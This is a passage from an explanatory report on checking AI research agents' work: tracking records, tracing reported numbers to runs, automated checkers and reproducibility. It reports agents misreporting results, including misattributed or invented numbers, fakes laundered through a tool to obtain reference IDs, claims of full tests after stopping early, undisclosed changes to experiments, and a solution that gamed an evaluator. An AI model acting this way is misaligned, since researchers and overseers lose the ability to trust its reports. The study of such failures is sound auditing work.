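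Timestamps can also be wrong. In MLflow, the program that logs a run supplies them, so they are only as accurate as the clock on its machine. If that clock jumps backwards during training, an early accuracy can have the latest timestamp, and MLflow will show it as the run's current value. If several values share the latest timestamp, MLflow returns the largest, which is the best accuracy but the worst loss. The script for the 36 runs avoids both problems by sorting on the step. Two values at the same step suggest that someone resumed the run or added a value later.

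The recorded commit can also be misleading. On a shared cluster, a job may wait in a queue for hours while its author keeps editing the code. In *MLXP*, Arbel and Zouaoui (2024) warn that the job may then run the edited version. If the agent recorded the commit when it submitted the job, that commit won't match the code that produced the result. Saving a copy of the code with each job prevents this.

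The server may be gone by the time a reader looks for it, because laboratories close accounts and switch off machines. Its address may also change. Weights & Biases has posted a notice that the web domain for all its services will change on September 30, but the notice doesn't give the year. Links in older papers will break unless the old addresses redirect. Researchers should therefore list the run IDs in the paper's text and deposit an export in a permanent archive.

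### Has anyone opened a server to readers?

A limited search found no published study of a research agent in which readers could query the tracking server, although some may exist. Researchers who share agents' records tend to publish files instead. For example, Wong published the ledgers, and Lee and colleagues published the agents' working directories.

Some agent systems already use read-only access internally. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (Jabbarvaziri, 2026) describes an agent with a tool that can query its stored results but not change them. The system also rejects any new version of the training code that removes the commands for evaluating the model and logging the result. This makes the records more complete, though it doesn't ensure that the logged values are correct. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a website for viewing the records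 of agents' performance on benchmarks. The website can't launch experiments or edit scores, but another part of the system can write to the same database.

The closest case in agent research is *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), in which one agent spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition model. It submitted around 150 training jobs, which used about 2,400 GPU-hours. Every job sent its accuracy after each epoch to a tracking service, which had a separate project for each phase of the research. The researchers supplied the agent's research log and a table of its hypotheses with the paper, and they plan to release the training code and tracking exports once a journal or conference accepts it.

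With the exports, a reader could answer questions that the paper leaves open. The agent tested roughly 100 hypotheses with its 150 jobs, and a list of all the runs would show what the other jobs were. The table of hypotheses also skips from H43 to H46. The table covers only submitted hypotheses, so the agent may never have submitted H44 and H45, which a reader could confirm from the server's records.

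The accuracy histories would also help a reader judge the agent's smallest improvements. The agent kept one change to the model because accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, rose from 95.09% to 95.10%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so if the agent used all of them, the gain was one more image classified correctly. The researchers did not repeat every accepted change with several seeds, but the accuracies from neighbouring epochs would at least show whether the score normally moved by more than 0.01 percentage points.

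Exports released only after acceptance come too late for the reviewers deciding on the paper. Safdar and Saadeldin withheld the training code to keep their submission anonymous, and a live tracking project could also break anonymity because its records may name the people who created the runs. A snapshot with the names removed would let reviewers make these checks before they decide.

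## How can a reported number be traced to the run that produced it?

The invented paper with 36 runs listed the IDs of the six runs it used, so the reader knew which records to fetch. Without such a list, a reader has only the number and a folder that may hold thousands of results. Someone can search for the number's source after the paper is finished, or the agent can record the source as it writes.

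### Why finding the number in the files proves little

Finding a reported number somewhere in the agent's files is very weak evidence that a run produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched for numbers that their annotators had labelled by hand as traceable or unsupported. The search found a match for every traceable number, but also for 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other.

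Searching the files for a reported number can't expose a misattributed one, because that number does appear in the files. It may also miss an invented number that matches an entry by accident. In one agent's files, the value 0.1000 matched 24 different entries.

The same problem occurs outside experimental research. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 540 questions about US financial filings. One question asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive, a video-game company, the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appeared in a real filing but was the holding of just one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

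Zhu and colleagues separately scored whether an agent copied a number correctly and whether the number referred to the right organisation, quantity, period and unit. Of the claims that failed at least one check, 68% to 82% had the right digits but the wrong meaning, depending on the agent. The scoring rules also put correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs in this group. Without those cases, the share was 54% to 72%.

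### Matching the words as well as the value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so anyone who runs it on the same files gets the same result. It works in six steps:

1. It extracts numbers from the paper's source text if they have a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It also saves each number's context, which is the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
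2. It lists the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, along with their labels. In a log, the label is the whole line. In a structured file, it is the series of names that leads to the value. The checker flags bulk data, such as tables with more than 200 rows, because a summary figure rarely comes from there.
3. It finds the entries that agree with the reported value after rounding.
4. It scores how many words each matching entry shares with the claim.
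5. It repeats the search with slightly altered values, called *decoys*, to see whether they score as well.
6. It gives a verdict.

The list in step 2 leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number the agent typed there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.

For step 3, suppose the paper reports the value v with d decimal places, and an entry in the files has the value u. They match if

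|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages, the checker also tries 100u, so 8.04% matches 0.0804.

For step 4, let C be the set of words in the claim's context, and E the set of words in the entry's label and file path. Common words such as "the" don't count. The score is

s = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Here |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of distinct words across both sets. Shared words raise the score, and long, generic labels lower it. If several entries outside the bulk data match, the checker keeps the highest score, S.

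A high score can still be luck in a folder full of similar results. In step 5, the checker therefore replaces v with v + k × 10⁻ᵈ, where k is ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 or ±10. For 0.4583, this gives ten decoys between 0.4573 and 0.4593. If n of the ten decoys score at least as high as the real value, then

p = (1 + n) ÷ 11

The checker *certifies* the number if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1, which requires the real value to beat every decoy. The number is *untraced* if no entry outside the bulk data has the value, and *unattributed* if such an entry exists but the number fails either test.

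Suppose the invented paper contains the sentence "The new method reaches a mean accuracy of 84.1%", and a file called "results" stores 84.1 under the label "new method, mean accuracy". The claim and the entry have five words each and share four, so there are six different words in all. The score is 4 ÷ (√6 × √5), or 0.73.

Suppose the paper wrongly gives the new method's mean as 82.9%, which is the baseline's mean. The entry "results: baseline, mean accuracy" shares only two words with the claim, so the score falls to 2 ÷ (√7 × √5), or 0.34, which is still well above 0.12. One of the decoys is 83.1, so the decoy test would catch the error if another configuration of the new method averaged 83.1. That configuration's label would fit the sentence better than the baseline's, and the checker would not certify 82.9. If the files contained no such entry, the checker would certify the baseline's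 score as the new method's.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues work through two real claims. In the first, an agent wrote that the half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, and the better one was 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38 and no decoy scored as well, so the checker certified the number. The annotators also labelled it traceable.

The second claim was that an encoder, part of the agent's model, obtained a result of 0.1000. The best of the 24 matching entries was a training setting. It scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker left the number unattributed. The annotators labelled it "wrong source".

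### How often the checker is right

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed both thresholds before anyone labelled a number, so they could not have tuned them to the labels. The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled claims, and the annotators judged 78 of these traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). In the later sample, drawn after they finished the checker, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

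The checker initially treated text extracted from the finished paper as evidence, which would let a number in the paper count as evidence for itself. This mistake was corrected during the first round of labelling. Any similar tool has to exclude every copy of the paper from its search.

The checker achieves this precision by leaving most numbers undecided. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that it certifies only about a third of traceable numbers. They also tested its parts separately. The last column below shows how often each version accepted numbers the researchers had altered.

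| Rule | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) | Altered values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 158 | 50 | 87.4% |
| The value appears outside bulk data | 158 | 48 | 71.7% |
| The context score is also high enough | 95 | 8 | 18.9% |
| The value beats every decoy, whatever its score | 104 | 16 | 3.8% |
| Full checker | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |

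The context score alone catches almost as many misattributed numbers as it does with the decoy test. Adding the decoy test rejects only one more unsupported number, and it also rejects 17 traceable ones. The decoy test is worth adding if the reader suspects that the agent invented numbers, because it cuts the share of altered values accepted from 18.9% to 1.3%. A reader worried only about misattributed numbers could leave it out.

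The researchers also tried a score based on sentence embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. At a similar precision in the tuning data, this version certified 21 numbers in a later comparison, while the original certified 57. Exact words matter because labels in result files are often abbreviations such as "rel_l2_std", where the last three letters distinguish a standard deviation from a mean.

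The language model Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, many more than the checker, when given the annotators' instructions, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries. But it also accepted 19 of the 47 wrong-source numbers, while the checker accepted only seven of all 53 unsupported numbers.

The language model makes more errors partly because it accepts more numbers of every kind. On the 129 claims not used for tuning, about 11% of the numbers each method accepted were unsupported. The methods work better together, since 51 of the 52 claims that both accepted were traceable. When only the language model accepted a number, it was right 80% of the time, which is good enough to decide what to examine first but not to establish that the number is traceable.

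### Why "not certified" does not mean "false"

The checker did not certify 126 of the labelled claims, but annotators traced 80 of them, so treating every uncertified number as an error would be wrong in most cases.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the correct entry but scored it slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and most of its words were about the others. In six cases, neighbouring results had equally good labels, so the decoys scored as high as the real value. This could easily happen in the invented paper, which has ten similar configurations. In the other 18, a wrong entry scored highest, often a log line or a value with a vague label.

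An automatic checker can also have bugs. When Zhu and colleagues reviewed the failures their scoring program had recorded for Claude Opus 5.5, they found 18 kinds of scoring error. Fixing these raised the share of the agent's numbers scored as having the right meaning from 70.8% to 93.8%, so most of the apparent mistakes had come from the program. Anyone who publishes a failure rate from an automatic checker should first read a sample of the failures.

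### Differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on the rest of the benchmark. They obtained results for 99 of the 135 submissions, and most of the others were too large to process. These papers contain 14,577 eligible numbers.

| Agent | Papers checked | Numbers per paper | Certified | Value in no result file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 28 | 75.6% | 0.8% |
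| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 104 | 62.8% | 0.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 130 | 17.3% | 6.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 159 | 16.7% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 151 | 13.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 236 | 11.5% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 140 | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 104 | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 179 | 7.8% | 3.2% |

The two OpenAI agents score far higher than the others, although GPT-6 Astra's figure comes from only four papers with few numbers in them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from more traceable numbers rather than from files that are easier for the checker to read. In the labelled sample, the checker certified similar shares of the traceable numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol (50%) and for the other agents combined (49%).

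However, this comparison can't rule out a difference in readability. The researchers took about 40% of the sample from certified numbers, regardless of how many the checker had certified in the whole paper, which pushes the unadjusted recall towards the same figure for every agent. Judging by the table, recall seems to vary between agents. If the checker certifies 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's numbers and is right about nine times in ten, it must be finding more than half of that agent's traceable numbers, compared with about a third across the sample. Some of the gap may therefore come from result files whose labels use the same words as the paper. Clear labels help human readers too, but an agent with poor labels may report its numbers just as accurately.

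The same uncertainty affects the most surprising result. Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol with the benchmark's LLM judge, yet the checker certified only 14% of Opus's numbers. The researchers hypothesize that the judge, which applied two or three traceability criteria to each paper, examined a few headline results that were correct and missed problems in the rest. When they read 14 of Opus's uncertified numbers, they found some that were traceable but were in crowded sentences, and others that the agent seemed to have calculated while writing and never saved.

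### Recording the source while writing

The checker has to guess a number's source because the paper doesn't give it. An agent can prevent this by recording the source of each number as it writes. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) describes a system, older than the current agents, that linked each number in a manuscript to the lines of code that created it.

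Google's Science One, a more recent system, follows a principle called *chain of evidence*, under which every claim must lead through recorded steps to a source. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) divides this principle into completeness, meaning that every claim has a chain, and correctness, meaning that the chain supports the claim. A number must lead to a recorded output, a description of a method must lead to the code, and a citation must lead to a real publication. A conclusion must follow from other claims that have their own evidence.

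*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an evaluation program scores each attempted solution and the scores go into a read-only record. Before writing the paper, a language model drafts an outline and tags every factual claim with its source, such as a line in a log. Fixed rules check that the tagged files exist and that the main score comes from the best run. A language model then looks for contradictions and exaggerations, and the system rewrites the outline.

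The system writes the paper only after that. A component called the Claim Verifier compares each claim with its tagged source, and the system corrects or removes claims that fail. For numbers, the verifier searches within three lines of the tagged log line and accepts a difference of up to 5%.

A verifier passed 627 of 639 numerical claims in 15 papers. Meng and colleagues inspected the 12 failures and found at most four real mismatches. The others were the verifier's mistakes, such as treating the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result.

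The tolerance weakens this result because it can let small mix-ups pass. In the invented paper, the baseline's 82.9% is within 5% of the new method's 84.1%. If an agent tagged the baseline's log line and reported its score as the new method's, the number would pass. It could pass even with the correct tag if the two results were on neighbouring lines. Meng and colleagues describe no similar inspection of the 627 claims that passed, so their test provides little evidence about such errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker is much stricter here because it requires a match to the last reported digit.

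Science One also strips the tags from the final paper, so a reader with only the paper has to ask for the tagged draft and the logs to trace a number to its run.

The comparison with other systems shows why it helps to restrict what the writing model can use. Meng and colleagues checked 12 papers by The AI Scientist v2 and found that four reported a score from the wrong stage of the research. In one, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation, a test of a modified version of the program. The writing model had received summaries of every stage and took the number from the wrong one. In another, the reported score was worse than the real one, so these errors didn't always make the result look better.

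### Reference IDs for simulation results

The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes a stricter way of linking numbers to their sources in DREAMS, an agent system that runs simulations of materials. When a tool produces a result, DREAMS stores the value with the tool's settings, the agent's reasons for choosing them, and any earlier results used. Each entry gets a reference ID, which only a tool can create. Every number in the final report must carry one of these IDs.

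People can also mark the settings that most affect the answer. The agent must cite the earlier result behind each of these settings, and a program checks that the result exists and that its value matches the setting. A supervisor lists in advance the results the report must include, which makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient one.

These rules stop an agent from citing a result that doesn't exist, but the agent could still cite the wrong simulation. DREAMS therefore uses a language model to check whether each source makes sense for the claim. During development, this check caught a value that the agent had linked to a simulation's input file instead of the output file containing the calculated result.

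The developers tested the judge on 62 legitimate cases and 83 fakes, including invented values that the agent had passed through a calculator tool to give them a reference ID. As the judge, Claude Fable 5 approved three fakes and flagged one legitimate case, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved one fake and flagged ten legitimate cases.

The judge probably makes more errors than this on new kinds of fake, because the developers tuned its instructions on the same cases used to measure these rates. They say the whole verification system is work in progress and not part of their published paper. In one run they present, the judge used about a tenth of all the tokens, the units of text a language model processes.

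### Linking a measurement to its file

In a physical laboratory, an instrument usually writes a file, and someone then uses software to extract a number from it. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, examined what happens when a notebook stores the file and the number without linking them. They traced 26 hand-entered values. Thirteen matched what the notebook's software extracted from the attached files, four did not, and nine could not be compared because the software got no comparable value from any attached file.

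They then changed the notebook so that each stored value can include a record of its source file and the program and version that extracted it. If the value depends on a choice, such as which part of a surface scan to measure, the notebook saves that choice too. The choice matters because different regions gave coating heights between 230 and 770 nanometres. For a calculated value, the notebook, rather than the agent, applies a stored formula and records the inputs.

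A *drift check* later extracts every value again and reports any change in the file, the software or the result. Penkov and Shen tested this on 46 values from two studies recorded by language-model agents and found no changes. A script that did not use the notebook's extraction software closely reproduced 44 of the values from the original files. The other two matched only to within 4% and 10%, because the script selected data by a simpler method.

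The lack of drift is unsurprising because the notebooks were new and their files and software had had little time to change. The researchers have not yet tested the system over months of ordinary use. Penkov also owns the company that develops the notebook. A remaining weakness for auditors is that the notebook overwrites the old number when someone edits a value, although it records that an edit took place.

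### Combining both approaches

*VeriLoop* can insert logged values directly into a paper and can also trace the numbers in a finished one. Its tracer catches some errors that a comparison of words could miss. For example, it flags a reported gain that the log records as a loss, and a mean paired with a margin of error that never appears on the same line of a log. If a table row names a log file, the numbers in that row must come from that file.

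The tracer raised two false alarms among 289 decimals in 18 reports that the developers had judged sound. One was a midpoint that a script had calculated but not printed, and the other was a quotation from the input data. When the developers ran it on seven published papers by another system, AI-Researcher, it traced 152 of 184 decimals. They examined the other 32 and found that 25 were results the logs didn't support. One paper reported scores of up to 0.1226 on a measure of recommendation quality, while the highest score in any of its 12 logs was 0.0693.

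When a number is reported without a log file name, the tracer accepts a match in any log. The 152 traced decimals therefore passed a test much like the simple search for a value, so some could still be misattributed.

Inserting values automatically prevents typing errors, but the software can still insert the wrong value. One script in *Into the Unknown*, for example, inserted results from earlier runs in place of skipped ones. Other designs have not yet been tested on such cases. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes records that link claims to measurements, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that its checker has only been described, not built. *Paper Pilot* (2026) requires evidence for each claim before a manuscript is approved, but it has no software yet to validate the links between claims and evidence.

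### Correct links to wrong results

Even a perfect link shows only that the paper reports what is in the record. In one project that VeriLoop's developers examined, a script added up the errors for one segment of the data but divided by the size of the whole dataset, so every reported average error was wrong. The paper's figures matched the log, so the tracer flagged nothing. Two of the three language models that read the code detected the mistake, but Claude Sonnet missed it in all six attempts.

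Linking each number to its run also doesn't verify the description of the method. One Science One paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" whose search was guided by a language model, but the submitted code followed fixed routing rules and never called a language model. Google's announcement cites the phrase as an example of competing systems' errors, while the paper by Meng and colleagues reports it as Science One's own mistake.

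A score can also be genuine and still mislead. In a task about arranging database tables, one Science One solution moved values between columns, which raised its score but broke the table. The evaluation program didn't check for this, and two other systems found the same trick. A link from the paper to the evaluator's output would be correct, even though the solution had not solved the task as intended.

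## What does re-running the work add to reading its records?

Records can show that a number came from a particular run, but not whether another run would give the same number. To find that out, someone has to repeat the work. A reader can repeat three parts of an agent's project, and should expect a different degree of agreement from each:

| What the reader repeats | How closely the results should match | Why they may differ |
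|---|---|---|
| The analysis of saved outputs | Exactly, or to the last printed digit | Other library versions, random steps without a fixed seed |
| The experiments | Within the normal variation between runs | Seeds, hardware, library versions |
| The agent's whole session | Sometimes only in the broad conclusion | Random choice of words, server load, changes to the hosted model |

Suppose a reader checks the invented paper's 84.1% and gets 84.3%. If they only averaged the saved scores again, the files, the code or the paper contains a mistake. A difference of 0.2 points is unremarkable if they retrained the models.

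### Five studies that reproduced, and 40 objections

In Fujimura's project, a single command repeats the analysis and regenerates the results. It makes no AI calls, so a company's model update can't change the output. In each of the project's five studies, the research agent (GPT-6.1 Sol) had 12 hours to produce a draft, and no experiment could run for more than 30 minutes. The agent's records were append-only.

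The reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the command on a copy of the files, checked that the plans came before the results, and searched for earlier research on the same question. This took 20 to 73 minutes per study. The reported numbers came out the same in all five studies. In run 018, the regenerated paper and list of claims matched the originals byte for byte. The reviewer also refitted the main model and six control models, and they made exactly the same predictions as before.

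The reviewer nevertheless raised 40 objections: one critical, 25 moderate and 14 minor. The leading objection to each draft concerned its interpretation or design:

| Run | Question | Leading objection |
|---|---|---|
| 014 | Can satellite data reveal a year's change in tree cover? | The correction being tested had little to correct, so its lack of effect was predictable |
| 015 | What do published forecasts imply about several places being hot at once? | Much of the result followed from the mathematics of the forecasts |
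| 016 | How should researchers resample locations to track Swiss crop diversity? | One database supplied both the true answers and the labels used to audit them |
| 017 | Which training points help a model find small wetlands? | The abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that gave different results |
| 018 | Do satellite data help to match similar wetlands? | Planned null controls changed the result as much as the real data did |

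The critical objection was to run 018, the wetland study described in the first section. The records already included results from null controls, which repeat the analysis with the supposed cause removed, here by shuffling the satellite data or changing the random seed. The reviewer could therefore find the problem without a new experiment. Other objections, such as those that a guest editor of the agents' journal turned into scripts, do need one.

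The agent accepted 29 of the objections fully and 11 partly. Nobody reviewed the final versions, so we don't know whether the revisions solved the problems. Fujimura also points out that the reviewer ran the agent's own code, so the matching numbers don't rule out mistakes in that code or in the reference labels.

Fujimura also departed from the project's plan, which registered five runs in advance, 015 to 019, and excluded the pilot, run 014. After seeing the results of three of the registered runs, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot and never carried out run 019. The pilot used the same instructions, models and settings, and the paper discloses the change as a deviation. But the four registered runs that were carried out are better evidence than the total of five successes, which includes one that was already known and leaves out a run that might have failed.

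The agent's records contained errors too. In three runs, after software had condensed the agent's conversation to save space, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. This didn't affect the outcome, because every draft was at least 17 minutes early. Fujimura took all times from a separate log kept by the agent that managed the runs.

### Why the same seed can give a different result

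Exact agreement was a realistic goal for small calculations on one laptop, but it is much harder to achieve when training neural networks on GPUs. A seed fixes random choices such as a model's starting values and the order of the training data, but it doesn't fix the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the answer. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

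A GPU splits a long sum into parts and may add them in whatever order they finish, so rounding can make the result differ slightly between runs. Training can then magnify these differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of a model's starting values led to a very different trained model.

Software adds further variation. GPU libraries may switch between several routines for the same calculation while the program runs. According to *Mojo* (2026), upgrading cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks, can change the default routine even though the researcher's code stays the same. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, warns that results may differ between releases, between platforms, and between CPUs and GPUs, even with identical seeds. *Hyperparameter Optimization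 and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025) cites a finding that changing the hardware or compiler altered outputs about as much as changing the starting conditions.

Researchers can make some operations give the same result every time on one platform. But *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) describes research that concluded that controlling one source of variation does little unless the others are controlled too. A run record should therefore include the seed, the GPU model and the library versions. Even then, a reader who re-runs the work on different hardware will usually have to compare average scores rather than expect identical ones.

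### How close is close enough?

In the invented paper, the new method's three runs scored 83.5%, 84.1% and 84.7%, so their standard deviation is 0.6 points. Suppose a reader trains three more models with new seeds, and their scores vary by the same amount. If nothing but chance separates the two averages, the standard error of the difference between them is

0.6 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.49 points

To get a 95% range, the reader multiplies this by 2.78, the value from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom (two from each set of three runs). The multiplier is larger than the familiar 1.96 because six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The range is

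2.78 × 0.49 ≈ 1.4 points

Any repeat average between 82.7% and 85.5% is therefore compatible with the original, and that range includes the baseline's average of 82.9%. A reader who retrained only the new method could count the repeat as successful even if it showed no advantage over the baseline. It is better to repeat the baseline as well and compare the two gains. The original evidence is also weak by the same calculation, because the paper's gain of 1.2 points is smaller than the 1.4-point margin. Six runs are not enough to distinguish that gain from zero at the usual 5% level.

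If the reader trains models with ten seeds instead of three, the range narrows to about ±0.9. More seeds can't bring it much below ±0.7, because the original average comes from only three.

The reader should also expect the repeat to score slightly lower than the original, because new seeds won't reproduce any luck that helped the paper's configuration beat the other nine.

Reusing the original seeds would narrow the range of results if everything else were also identical, but on a GPU it may help little. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* recounts Summers and Dinneen's finding that the various sources of randomness have similar effects on training, so the sources that the seeds don't control could still produce nearly the full range.

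### Rules for repeating an experiment

The calculation allows for chance, but not for the possibility that the reader ran a different experiment from the one in the paper. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, separate these with a simple model:

Y = μ + D + ε

Y is the result of the repeat, and μ is the average result that many faithful runs of the described experiment would give. D is the shift caused by departing from the description, and ε is random variation. Averaging more runs reduces the effect of ε but leaves D unchanged. For example, one paper's released code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An agent that used this code obtained a loss (a measure of error) of 8.898, compared with 2.303 in the paper, and running more seeds would not have closed that gap. With the labels repaired, the loss was 2.288.

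To measure both kinds of error, Wang and colleagues had five people repeat experiments from 36 papers that the machine-learning conference ICML had highlighted in 2026. The people could use coding agents but were responsible for inspecting what the agents ran. Their rules would suit anyone checking an agent's research:

- Each person starts from the same version of the code on a separate server, and can't see the others' scripts or results.
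- If the paper leaves the seeds or the number of repetitions open, the person fixes them before seeing any scores.
- Nobody may adjust the procedure, or repeat a valid run, until the result approaches the published one.
- A result that disagrees with the paper stays in the record. Test runs and corrected runs go in separately, with the reasons for replacing them.
- If the paper reports an average over several seeds, each person has to produce the whole average.
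- If the paper and its code conflict, the person follows the paper.

The third rule guards against the most tempting mistake, which is to keep fixing "bugs" until the score reaches 84.1% and then stop. Someone who works this way will confirm almost any paper.

The five results for each number then set the tolerance. If s is their standard deviation, the published number must lie within 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5) of their average, or within 1% of the average if that is wider. Of 1,463 published numbers, 1,029 (70%) passed. For another 183, the experiments ran but gave incompatible results. Missing files, software conflicts or faulty code prevented checks on 186, and the other 65 needed too much computing power or restricted access. These papers all had public code and affordable experiments, so the pass rate for the whole conference could be lower.

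The tolerance widens as the five results vary more, so a noisy experiment is easier to "reproduce" than a stable one. Its 1% minimum is also generous when methods are close together. For an accuracy of 84.1%, it allows 0.84 points either way, which is most of the invented method's advantage.

### When an agent repeats the experiment

Few readers have five colleagues with spare servers, so other agents will probably do much of the re-running. Wang and colleagues gave four agents the papers and their original code and asked them to reproduce the 1,029 numbers that had passed. In one round, the agents produced 3,473 results within the tolerance, but an automated auditor rejected 330 of them for reasons such as copying a value without measuring it. A second auditor rejected about half as many. One agent measured a time of 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds, a projection for the full dataset.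 The measured times would also have been within the tolerance, so comparing the numbers with the paper could not have revealed the substitution.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, examined what goes wrong in such attempts. They found no shortcuts in 13 of 30 reproduction runs. The other 17 had one or more of these failures:

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early but claiming a full test | 16 | The agent ran one of three required configurations and skipped the baselines |
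| Changing the experiment without saying so | 6 | A pretrained model failed to download, so the agent trained one from scratch |
| Replacing the method | 5 | A text generator failed to compile, so the agent looked up exact matches instead |
| Testing at too small a scale | 4 | Simple models beat the paper's method, which reversed its conclusion |
| Saving correct numbers under the wrong names | 2 | A checking program reported errors that did not exist |

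The last of these is only a nuisance, but the others could mislead a reader in either direction. An agent that looks up the answers can appear to confirm a method it never ran, while a test that is too small can make a sound method look false. Comparing numbers gave little protection. When Yu and colleagues removed that comparison from their system, its average score fell by 0.7 points out of 44.2, compared with 5.5 points when they removed the check on whether the experiment followed the paper's logic.

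The agents in *RECLAIM* (2026) had even more trouble, reproducing the target result in 72 of 400 attempts. In 76 attempts the experiment ran but its result fell outside the tolerance, in 46 the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in nine it repeated a number that had come with the code.

A failed repeat may therefore reflect on the agent that attempted it more than on the paper. In *PaperDoctor* (2026), an automated tool managed to run 132 tests on leading ICML papers, and only 19 matched the reported number. When people in Wang and colleagues' study could run an experiment on such papers, about 85% of the numbers were compatible with those reported. The samples and tolerances differ, but it would be rash to blame the papers for a gap that large. Tests on AI-written papers failed in a different way in *PaperDoctor*. Of 86 tests, 68 stopped before any command ran, but 13 of the 18 that did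 run matched the reported number.

Better documentation prevents many of these failures. Wang and colleagues had an agent prepare a package for each paper, containing repaired code, installation instructions, a script to launch each experiment, and a guide explaining the choices made. With the package, the average success rate of the four agents rose from 76.4% to 92.6%. An agent that has just finished its own experiments already has most of this information and could save it for the next person.

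### Repeating the whole session

A reader could also give a new agent the original question and see whether it reaches the same answer. The new agent will almost certainly take different steps, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that runs with the same starting conditions often diverge within the first few percent of the text and end up with different strategies.

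Re-running a hosted model can produce a different output even when the random choice is removed. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of the model's arithmetic can depend on how many requests the server is handling. Exact repetition is possible if the model, software and hardware all stay fixed, but a customer of a hosted service rarely controls any of them.

The company may also replace the model. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, asked agents whether they could forecast simulated financial returns. OpenAI offered two of the models only under undated names, so Liu could not be sure that they had stayed the same, and ran both again on the same data. In 80 samples that contained a real signal, the share of cases in which GPT-6.1 Terra answered that its forecast would work fell from 84% to 71%, while GPT-6.1 Sol's share went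 from 57% to 59%. Terra's drop could be due to chance or to an unannounced update.

Discoveries are harder to repeat than routine improvements. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent attempted several scientific problems four times each. Gains from ordinary engineering, such as a stronger base model, recurred in every run. On one problem, success depended on finding an unusual way to restate the training objective, and the agent found it in only two of the four runs. A single failed re-run of a successful session would therefore not disprove the original discovery.

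Repeating sessions is a good way to learn how dependable an agent is, but it does little to verify any one result. Measuring dependability also takes many repetitions. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, for a set of 500 programming tasks, it takes about nine runs to detect a 2-point improvement in an agent's success rate and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

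The code an agent leaves behind is much easier to repeat than the session that produced it. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026), the model's provider offered no way to set a seed, so the researchers repeated the sessions and reported how much the results varied. They then used fixed seeds to run the scheduling programs that the agents had written.

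### Checking an answer without repeating the search

Some results can be checked without repeating the search that found them. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an agent system that looks for objects a program can check, such as smaller circuits or larger error-correcting codes. Ganesan says that rerunning a session will produce different proposals, but this doesn't weaken the results, because a reader who has the object can test it directly.

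One of its targets was a sorting network, a fixed list of comparisons that puts any set of inputs in order. The best known network for 31 inputs uses 180 comparisons. A network that sorts every combination of zeros and ones will sort any inputs, so the checking program only had to test those combinations. It tested all of them, about 2.1 billion, in about 15 seconds. The agents found a network with 179 comparisons that failed on just one combination. The full check found this fault, which a random sample would almost certainly have missed, and the system reported no improvement.

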